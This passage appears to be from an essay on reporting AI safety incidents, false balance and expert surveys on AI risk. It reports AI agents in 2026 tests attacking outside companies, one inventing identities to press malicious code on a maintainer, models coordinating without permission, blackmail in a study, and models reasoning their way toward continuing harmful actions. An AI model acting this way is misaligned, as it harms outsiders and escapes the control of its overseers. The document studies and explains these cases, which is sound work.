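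*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's announcement does not contain it. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as describing only "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute criticizes the word in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and talk of going rogue can hide the human decisions that made this possible. In the same article Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped different failures together. He says nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases.

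Mitchell's description fits the Anthropic incidents better than the one at AISI, where nobody had asked the agent to deceive a software maintainer. Some of AISI's prompts contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may explain part of the behaviour. But AISI reports that in other runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve it properly. A reporter would need to mention both the faulty prompts and these other runs to avoid making the agent look more sinister or more innocent than the evidence allows.

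### When the first account changes

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic also said that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Nolan's decision to attribute the statement about Claude's belief to Anthropic turned out to be wise.

In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of its explanation. It had inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote while working, and now said that this evidence alone did not justify such strong claims. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the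 model as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

Nolan also reported the July account's reassuring finding that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. When the researchers reran that case, the model kept attacking most of the time, so they concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Reporters could not have known this in July, but they could have told readers that the model had been seen to stop only once.

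In its September account, Anthropic also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search. A newsroom that covered the July announcement therefore had good reason to return to the story, especially if it had told readers what Claude believed.

### One in 23,500 or 80 percent

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Its researchers later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

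A writer could calm readers with the first, smaller figure or alarm them with the 80 percent, and either figure would be accurate. The smaller one covers an enormous number of runs on several models, but most of those runs may never have given a model both a reason and a way to attack an outsider. The 80 percent comes from a single model in a situation designed to tempt it. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks outsiders when people use it for ordinary work.

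Reporters need to take the same care with AISI's numbers. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs (8 percent). Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. AISI used it in 43 runs, so its rate was 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its task in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did.

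Even the 21 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate attacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the count along with the conditions readers needed to interpret it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safety filters, and it had not told the models to stay off the internet. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

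### Does an engineered test show nothing?

The result is meaningful even though the researchers arranged so much of the test, which leads some people to dismiss it. Engineers also arrange crash tests, and they still learn about a car from the damage. Nor did the blackmail scenario force the result, since even the model that blackmailed most often did something else in 4 percent of attempts. A test like this can show that a behaviour is possible, which is enough to refute anyone who says that it never happens.

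A better objection is that a model may behave badly because it has guessed that its surroundings aren't real, so its behaviour may not show that it would be dangerous in a real setting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in one.

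Anthropic is somewhat more cautious about drawing conclusions from tests of its newer models. These models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is unsure how far the results apply elsewhere. The two positions are compatible. A model's misbehaviour is weaker evidence about the real world if the model has said it is in a simulation, but after Mythos 5 nobody should treat such a statement as a complete excuse.

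Tests in which nothing goes wrong have limits too. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulations of work inside an AI company that the models could not reliably tell from real use. The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which is reassuring about situations like those. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that more general reassurance is hard to get because finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

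Researchers arranged the simulations in which models behaved well, just as they arranged the blackmail study. A columnist who dismisses the blackmail study as artificial therefore can't use those simulations to declare AI safe, and one who takes the study seriously should tell readers about them too.

The summer's incidents provide stronger evidence than any simulation does that AI models can harm outsiders without being told to. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that people should take them "extremely seriously", because similar behaviour had appeared in models from several developers. The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. In Anthropic's cases, the models kept to the exercise they had been given and showed no sign of goals of their own. OpenAI's models exchanged messages and divided up work without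 permission. That is closer to what people fear, but still far from a permanent loss of human control.

### What a report of a test must contain

Readers can judge a test for themselves only if the reporter gives them these facts:

- Whether any AI system ran at all, and whether its actions could reach anyone outside the test.
- Which model the testers used, and which of its normal safeguards they had switched off.
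- What they told the model to do, what they told it about its surroundings, and what acceptable options it had.
- What the model did, as distinct from what it wrote about its reasons.
- How many times it did so, out of how many attempts, and whether the testers had picked the scenario because it produced the behaviour.
- Who ran the test, whether they have an interest in the result, and whether anyone else has repeated it.
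- What the testers say they don't know.

A news story can cover most of this in a paragraph, which for the AISI incident might read: "In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off their makers' safety filters. In ten runs, nine of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, an AI agent acted against outside people or organisations. One agent invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere."

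## Balance and false balance

After describing an AI test accurately, a reporter will often quote one person who finds it alarming and another who thinks it means nothing. Journalists call this balance. In 1989, the media scholar Robert Entman described it as presenting the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side of a significant dispute and giving them roughly equal attention. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. A story can have this fault even if every quotation is accurate and correctly attributed.

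### What balance is for

In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, the philosopher Giulia Terzian traces the practice of balance to the first half of the twentieth century, when British and American journalists were trying to establish themselves as a neutral profession. Balance is fair to the people in a story, since a company accused of recklessness gets a chance to answer. It also restrains reporters who have already made up their minds.

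Balance also gives some protection from error. Rietdijk and Archer (2021), in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, cite the journalist Nick Davies on the BBC's online newsroom in 2005, where staff had five minutes after a story broke to publish a one-line version, write four paragraphs and check the story. Nobody working at that speed can establish which side of a technical dispute is right, but they can quote both accurately.

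Citizens also need to hear about unresolved disputes. If Congress is considering a pause in AI development, voters need the best arguments for and against it. An editor who printed only one side would make part of the voters' decision for them.

These reasons are much weaker when one side has nearly all the evidence. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals, although public documents showed that they were not. Terzian cites a study of how the BBC handled the claim. Its fact-checkers rejected it on the website, but its main evening television news gave only the prime minister's statement and the Labour leader's rebuttal, so viewers who never visited the website did not hear the fact-checkers' conclusion.

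### Three forms of false balance

Rietdijk and Archer describe three ways journalists produce false balance. One is to give an outlying expert as much attention as the majority. Their example is Lennart Bengtsson, a climate scientist with undisputed credentials who questions the models behind the main international reports on climate change. Interviewing him is not wrong in itself, but if someone like him appears in every story, audiences may conclude that climate scientists are divided.

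Journalists also set non-experts against experts. In April 2020 The Sun promised its readers a debate between "two experts" on when Britain should end its coronavirus lockdown. They were a professor of international public health and Toby Young, an associate editor of an online magazine.

Rietdijk and Archer add a form of false balance that they believe nobody had discussed before, in which a journalist answers evidence with an irrelevant fact. In 2014 an American television presenter responded to a government report on climate change by saying that a quarter of Americans were sceptical and that the Northeast had just had a terrible winter. She may have wanted her guest to correct the sceptics, but neither point was evidence against the report. If a researcher said that AI poses little danger, a presenter would make the same mistake by replying that most Americans are worried about it.

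Who counts as a non-expert depends on the question. A machine-learning researcher knows how models learn, but perhaps not how governments would respond if a model carried out an attack. Rietdijk and Archer also warn against treating value judgments as something only experts may discuss. A nurse deserves as much of a hearing as a computer scientist on how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting for faster medical progress.

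They think false balance often comes from the fear of looking biased and isn't usually caused by dishonesty. Even a reporter who tries hard to be truthful and impartial may feel obliged to include every opinion. They therefore want journalists to cultivate courage as well as truthfulness and impartiality. They accept that employers also have to provide time, because courage won't help much in a newsroom that allows five minutes for a story.

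### When balance conflicts with reliability

Gerken (2019), in *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, treats the problem as a conflict between two ideals that journalists already hold:

- **Balanced Reporting:** science reporters should, where feasible, report opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them.
- **Reliable Reporting:** science reporters should, where feasible, report the hypotheses with the most reliable basis and avoid reporting those without one.

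When a well-supported hypothesis has an unsupported rival, a reporter can't satisfy both ideals.

Some critics would ban balance from science reporting. Gerken thinks this goes too far, because science depends on people challenging accepted ideas from many directions. Science reporters are often laypeople who can't tell which side of an obscure dispute is right, in which case it may be reasonable to report both. A complete ban would also seem to rule out stories that explain a myth in order to refute it.

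A milder solution would keep both balance and reliability as ideals but give reliability priority whenever they conflict. Gerken objects that this would still make reporters leave out too much. A new hypothesis has no reliable basis until somebody tests it. Scientists also investigate some unlikely hypotheses, such as a possible side effect of a drug, to rule them out. And people outside the mainstream may raise a good question but lack the resources to answer it.

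Gerken's own solution is to revise both ideals. Scientific support comes in degrees, and scientists can usually explain what it consists of, so reporters can present several hypotheses if they indicate how strong the scientific support for each one is and what kind it is. Under Inclusive Reliable Reporting, they should favour the best-supported hypothesis by giving this information. Under Epistemically Balanced Reporting, they should present opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects it. The two principles are compatible because describing the support accurately already favours the better-supported hypothesis.

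Neither principle requires a reporter to include an opposing view. A story about the movement of tectonic plates need not mention people who think the Earth is flat, but if it does, it must make clear that they have no scientific case. Even a short report can meet this standard. Gerken's example is a 2019 CNN story on the MMR vaccine and autism. It reported that Wakefield had altered or misrepresented information about the 12 children in his study, and quoted an expert who counted 17 earlier studies, from seven countries, that contradicted him.

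A story about Anthropic's blackmail study could quote a critic who calls it contrived. Readers would also need to know how the researchers set up the test and whether the critic has contrary results.

Gerken admits that reporters sometimes lack the time, space or understanding to explain the evidence, and in such cases he would often let them just favour the most reliable hypothesis. His principles work best when there is plenty of scientific support to compare. Forecasts that AI will take over within three years and forecasts that it never will both have little scientific support, and a reporter following Gerken would have to tell readers so.

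### How an even debate misleads a careful listener

In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate Philip Foster, a climate change denier, on "Is climate change real?" Read refused, and a virologist took his place. Terzian uses the programme to explain how such a debate affects people who listen in good faith.

Most listeners cannot examine climate data themselves, so they rely on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the other evidence is. The BBC gave them misleading evidence of this kind by inviting Foster, which suggested that his view was credible, and by choosing a debate, which suggested that scientists had not settled the question. A listener who trusts the BBC and knows little else about the subject may rationally suspend judgment.

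Terzian compares this to a newspaper story about two art historians who disagree over whether a painting is genuine. Readers will sensibly keep an open mind. But if the story leaves out that one historian used a method nearly all other art historians reject, readers will get the wrong idea of the evidence even though they responded reasonably to what they read.

The other guest can't easily repair the damage, because inviting Foster implies that he is worth hearing, however badly he argues. If a presenter exposed him as incompetent, listeners would wonder why the BBC had invited him. The station may have hoped that he would discredit himself. Some listeners would understand that, but the station could foresee that others would hear two respectable opinions.

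Terzian therefore blames the news organisation, which chose the format freely and could have predicted the result. It was reckless if it knew the risk and negligent if it never considered it. After years of criticism, a broadcaster like the BBC can't claim it didn't know. The complaint resembles Goldberg's "should have known", but it concerns the broadcaster's knowledge of its audience rather than of the climate. Individual journalists usually deserve less blame because they have less say over the format.

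The argument applies only where suspending judgment is the wrong response. An even debate on whether AI models have ever broken out of a test environment would lead listeners to doubt something that OpenAI itself has reported. Many would also suspend judgment after an even debate on whether AI will kill us all, but that may be roughly what the evidence warrants. A presenter can avoid much of the harm by stating the settled facts and saving the debate for the open question.

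### How American newspapers covered global warming

The best-known evidence of false balance is a count of newspaper articles. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, for news stories on global warming published from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 stories and randomly sampled 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

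| Treatment of human causes | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Only the case for human causes | 5.88% |

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage of global warming emphasised human causes. Balanced accounts became common from 1990, as a small group of sceptics gained influence and politicians began to use their findings. Meanwhile, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was becoming more confident that humans were responsible.

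The Boykoffs also examined 367 articles on what to do about global warming, and found that 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to urgent, compulsory measures and cautious, voluntary ones. They call this bias too, but their case here is weaker. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts that there was false balance about the science, but objects that the Boykoffs confuse scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. That objection seems right, because evidence of warming does not determine who should pay to stop it, just as evidence that an AI model attacked outsiders does not determine whether governments should halt training.

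The count doesn't measure what the newspapers' readers believed. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which Americans already strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. But people can accept a conclusion and still underestimate how many scientists share it. According to the *Consensus Handbook*, people think on average that about 67 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the true figure is 97 percent. Experiments can test whether balanced stories contribute to such mistakes.

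### What two quotations do to readers

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave people different news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Rietdijk and Archer report that those who read a balanced article were less certain that there was no link, and more likely to think scientists were divided, than those who read other articles. But participants had only the articles to rely on. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether balance also misleads people who have the exact figures.

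Three of the experiments, with 195, 300 and 301 participants recruited online in the United States, were about films. For each of ten unnamed films, participants saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review, and knew that Koehler had chosen them for that reason. These participants distinguished less sharply than those who saw only the counts between films that critics agreed were good and films that critics disagreed about.

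The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. Their estimates for the good films averaged 84, compared with 89 among people who saw only the table. A quotation that people read carefully may therefore have more influence than one they skim.

In a fourth experiment, Koehler analysed the answers of 393 people who each read one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists that agreed and disagreed with it. For example, 93 percent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as those on fuel economy, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from each side. The comments made people see less agreement among the economists when the panel was nearly unanimous,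 but had little effect when the panel was divided.

People who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. Both effects were small, with a partial eta squared (the share of the remaining variation in answers that an effect accounts for) of 0.028 for perceived agreement and 0.019 for policy.

One possible explanation is that people find it hard to allow for how evidence was selected. In an older study that Koehler cites, people who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. Similarly, people may give too much weight to a comment from an economist who rejects the carbon tax, even when they know that few economists do.

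Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed rather than what people believed themselves, and did not test scientific topics. Earlier studies of science news had mixed results. In one, conflicting articles made people less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about another.

Three more recent experiments on climate change support the worry about balance. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. This should trouble producers who invite a non-expert and assume the audience will give that guest's views less weight.

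### What a statement about the weight of evidence can repair

Weight-of-evidence reporting means stating each position and telling the audience how much evidence or expert support it has. The science journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody asks reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and to tell readers this, while still noting that other views exist.

Telling audiences about expert consensus does some good. In one vaccine experiment that Gerken reviews, people who read about the strength of the evidence and the scientific consensus were more certain that vaccines and autism are unrelated than people who read about a controversy. In another experiment, described by Koehler, figures on expert agreement did more to offset the effect of false balance on readers' own beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of scientists from the majority. Northwestern University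 (2022) reports that in Imundo and Rapp's research, stressing the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to deniers.

But such statements don't fully correct the distortion. In a study of environmental news, telling readers that one expert held a minority view did not entirely remove the effect of quoting both experts. Koehler's participants saw precise numbers, and the conflicting comments still influenced them. Since everyone in those experiments saw the numbers, we can't tell from the results how much worse the distortion would have been without the numbers.

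Researchers also disagree about whether people who learn of a consensus change their own minds. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, Kahan (2017) reanalysed an experiment in which participants read a message about scientists' agreement on climate change. He found that they did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for public action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs, and supported this with a large replication, though they said it influenced support for public action only indirectly.

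Explaining the evidence may work better than counting experts. Gerken notes that much of what researchers call weight-of-evidence reporting is really "weight of experts", because readers learn how many scientists agree but not why. Some readers may take a statement about consensus as a sign of partisan values. Gerken cites a study in which people became more willing to accept human-caused warming after learning how the greenhouse effect works or seeing climate statistics. When Gerken published his own principles, nobody had directly tested them.

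A report can have other faults even if it labels a claim as baseless. Chua, an editor at the news site Semafor, warns in *Collier Award Issue Spotlight* against chasing a striking quotation and then adding a line to say that it is untrue, because this still lets the most extreme voices define the debate. Chua also thinks reporters too readily accept the questions that activists want them to ask. Reporters could have covered the effects of climate change in the time they spent on whether it was real. If a programme's whole AI item is about whether everyone will die, it may never cover who was supposed to be monitoring the tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

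### The BBC's guidance on due weight

The BBC's term for this approach is "due weight". Gerken quotes its 2018 editorial guidelines: "minority views should not necessarily be given equal weight to the prevailing consensus". The BBC had started workshops on false balance for its reporters after a 2011 review of its science coverage. In 2014 its governing body, the BBC Trust, told it to try to establish where scientific agreement lay and make that clear to audiences. Vanden Heuvel, in *The Distorting Reality of 'False Balance' in the Media*, welcomed this as a rare case of a major news organisation taking meaningful steps against false balance.

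The guidance did not end the practice, since the debate in Cambridgeshire took place four years later. In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy said that everyone should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately, even if they believe the Earth is flat. "Appropriately" leaves room for due weight, so a programme about geology might give a flat-Earther no time at all. But a producer with an hour to book guests would learn little from the remark. The guidance is also easiest to follow when there is a consensus, and there is none on AI catastrophe.

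### Dissenters who turn out to be right

Many people dislike journalists weighing views for them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused the Boykoffs of arguing for censorship in favour of special interests. The institute had an interest in the dispute, because the Boykoffs had named it as one of the industry lobby groups that influenced American climate policy. Its worry still deserves an answer. Reporters may lack the knowledge to say where the evidence points, and the majority view among experts is sometimes wrong, as it was in the early 1980s, when few doctors believed that bacteria caused stomach ulcers.

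A reporter can say that nearly all specialists hold a view, and give their reasons, without deciding whether they are right. She can check both how widely the view is held and what reasons they give for it. Giving two positions equal space still requires judgment, because she has to decide which positions deserve it and who should speak for them.

Reporters can weigh views without silencing anyone. Gerken's principles leave room for minority hypotheses, and Rietdijk and Archer would sometimes give dissenters more attention than their numbers alone justify, because outsiders can overturn accepted ideas. Suppose a reporter in 1985 had written that few doctors accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers, then described the evidence for it. She would have treated its supporters fairly without exaggerating their numbers. If she had reported only how many doctors agreed, the supporters would have looked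 wrong until the majority changed its mind, so describing the evidence is particularly important when dissenters are right.

Reporters may still misjudge where the weight of the evidence lies. In early 2020, a journalist who assumed that health officials' advice against masks reflected the weight of the evidence would have misled people. They can reduce this risk by saying whose judgment they are relying on, when those people gave it and what might change it.

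Columnists have more freedom than reporters. The Online News Association's teaching module *Balance and fairness* asks whether journalists with an open point of view still owe their audience balance, but doesn't answer. Columnists probably don't owe opponents equal space, since readers know they are getting one person's judgment. But a columnist who writes that only cranks fear AI, or that every serious researcher expects it to kill us, is making a claim about the weight of expert opinion, which readers can fairly expect to be accurate.

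## Fair coverage when AI experts disagree

Anyone who accuses a programme of false balance claims to know how informed opinion divides. On vaccines and autism, a critic can point to the studies and to what doctors conclude from them. But people who write about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the experts agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and how to address them would produce "no clear majority".

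The treaty proposal cites a survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. That is a large minority, but it is not a consensus. A majority of the same researchers, 58 percent, put the chance at 5 percent or more.

### The survey everyone cites

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that survey, which the research group AI Impacts led in October 2023. The researchers wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each a $50 reward. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778, or 15 percent, responded. Besides the question about extremely bad outcomes, each participant saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent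 and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What could cause this outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The researchers' estimates cover both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it is wrong to report them as estimates of extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does this when it gives researchers' "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It also uses the mean, which is nearly three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

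The second question asks about losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people who saw this question gave a median twice as high as the median for the broader question. A smaller group had done the same in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related criticism that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea of extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions produced similar answers, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that one oddly worded question or many dropouts skewed the results, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because all four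 questions mention extinction.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not what worried them most. But a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of disaster may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The two surveys can therefore both be right, and a journalist who cites either should quote the question.

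Grace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey's forecasts. AI researchers are experts on AI but aren't known to be skilled forecasters. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they didn't reach even odds on machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question.

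Another problem is that 85 percent of the people invited did not respond. For each of the three questions, at least 41 percent of the respondents who saw it gave a probability of 10 percent or more. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 6 percent, and if all of them would have, about 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible. The invitation was vague about the subject, and the survey team looked for signs of a large bias and found none. Still, the result describes only the researchers who answered.

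The survey also records only what researchers thought in 2023. They expected it to take about 22 years for AI to prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, but by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were producing hundreds of mathematical results. Researchers who were so wrong about the speed of progress may have changed their minds about the danger, but we can't tell from their old answers in which direction. The survey is still the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, compares its answers with those of 241 language models. Agreement between a chatbot and the researchers would be poor evidence that either is right, since chatbots learn partly from what researchers write.

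### What newer surveys add

The best recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, alongside "superforecasters", who have done unusually well at predicting events. It asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

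| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | Median expert: by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A headline could accurately give experts' estimate for this century as 2 percent or as 10 percent, but either figure would mislead readers if the headline left out the condition. Comparing these figures with the 5 percent from 2023 would not show a trend, because the two surveys counted different outcomes. An AI catastrophe that killed a billion people but left the rest free to recover would count only in the newer survey, while a permanent loss of human power with few deaths would count only in the earlier one. A median also doesn't show how widely the panellists disagreed.

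The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error in its wording, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events, not how likely each kind of progress was. An expert could expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be certain that progress will be moderate, because she thinks those colleagues will misjudge it.

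*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said that faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys' questions differ. Wanting to slow down also does not imply a high estimate of the risk, since someone who puts it at 2 percent could want the same.

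### Who counts as an expert

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how much a survey's results depend on who is included. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent did AI safety research. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

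Asked how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The average for all respondents was 3.13, which is slight agreement. If we weight the three groups equally, the same answers average 2.80, which is slight disagreement. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so another ten might have answered differently.

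A journalist's choice of survey statements matters as much as their choice of experts. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks. A columnist could write an alarming or a reassuring article depending on which figure they used.

The safety researchers' views may deserve more weight because these researchers have studied the question. Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Understanding the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to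 read them and to choose safety research as a career. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods.

Self-selection can greatly skew survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as the 2023 survey to people attending a Harvard event on AI and existential risk. Beforehand, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who were already worried were more likely to attend.

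Academics may avoid speculating about AI catastrophe out of habit. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher explains that the field overpromised, lost its good name during the AI winters, and then came to prefer rigorous results to predictions. A professor who declines to speculate about extinction is therefore not necessarily saying that it is unlikely. The researcher also notes that colleagues now struggle to name a task that AI surely won't be able to do soon.

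People inside the companies know things that none of these groups do. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it. Some current and former staff have given much higher numbers than the surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All these people chose to speak, and readers cannot tell from the number of signatures how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign. As with Coxon, their careers and shares could bias them in either direction.

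The median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, though reporters might expect forecasters to be the calmer group.

Since expertise depends on the question, a reporter can ask company staff what is in development and ask safety researchers how control of AI might fail. Social scientists may know more than either group about whether governments would respond in time, but the surveys of AI authors don't include them.

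### The state of the written case

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three scholars of technology and society from Fribourg and Karlsruhe, examined the arguments about AI and existential risk rather than how many people accept them. For *AI going rogue?*, they searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on the subject, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three read each paper. They describe a fragmented literature full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

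Bareis and colleagues complain that many papers assume AI will become conscious or self-aware without showing how, and that almost none consider the chips, money, data centres and politics on which AI depends. Some papers also give exact probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate, which Bareis and colleagues argue gives the writers an air of authority. They apply this criticism to reassuring numbers too, citing a paper suggesting that language-model agents could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

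This is a serious finding for journalists, who may assume that a peer-reviewed paper has solid grounds for its forecast. The finding has limits, though. The three did not count how many claims lacked support, and their verdict depends on their own reading. They covered only peer-reviewed work, not the books, blogs and company reports that make up much of the debate. Their search also predates the blackmail study and the break-ins of summer 2026. An argument that AI could escape control need not assume that AI is conscious, so the weakness of papers that do assume this does not count against arguments that don't. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the review gives no reason to think the risk is zero.

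### The Washington Post's sentence about most experts

In April 2026 The Washington Post published a story about groups that recruit video makers to warn of AI catastrophe. The version in The Philadelphia Inquirer says, without citing a survey, that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species".

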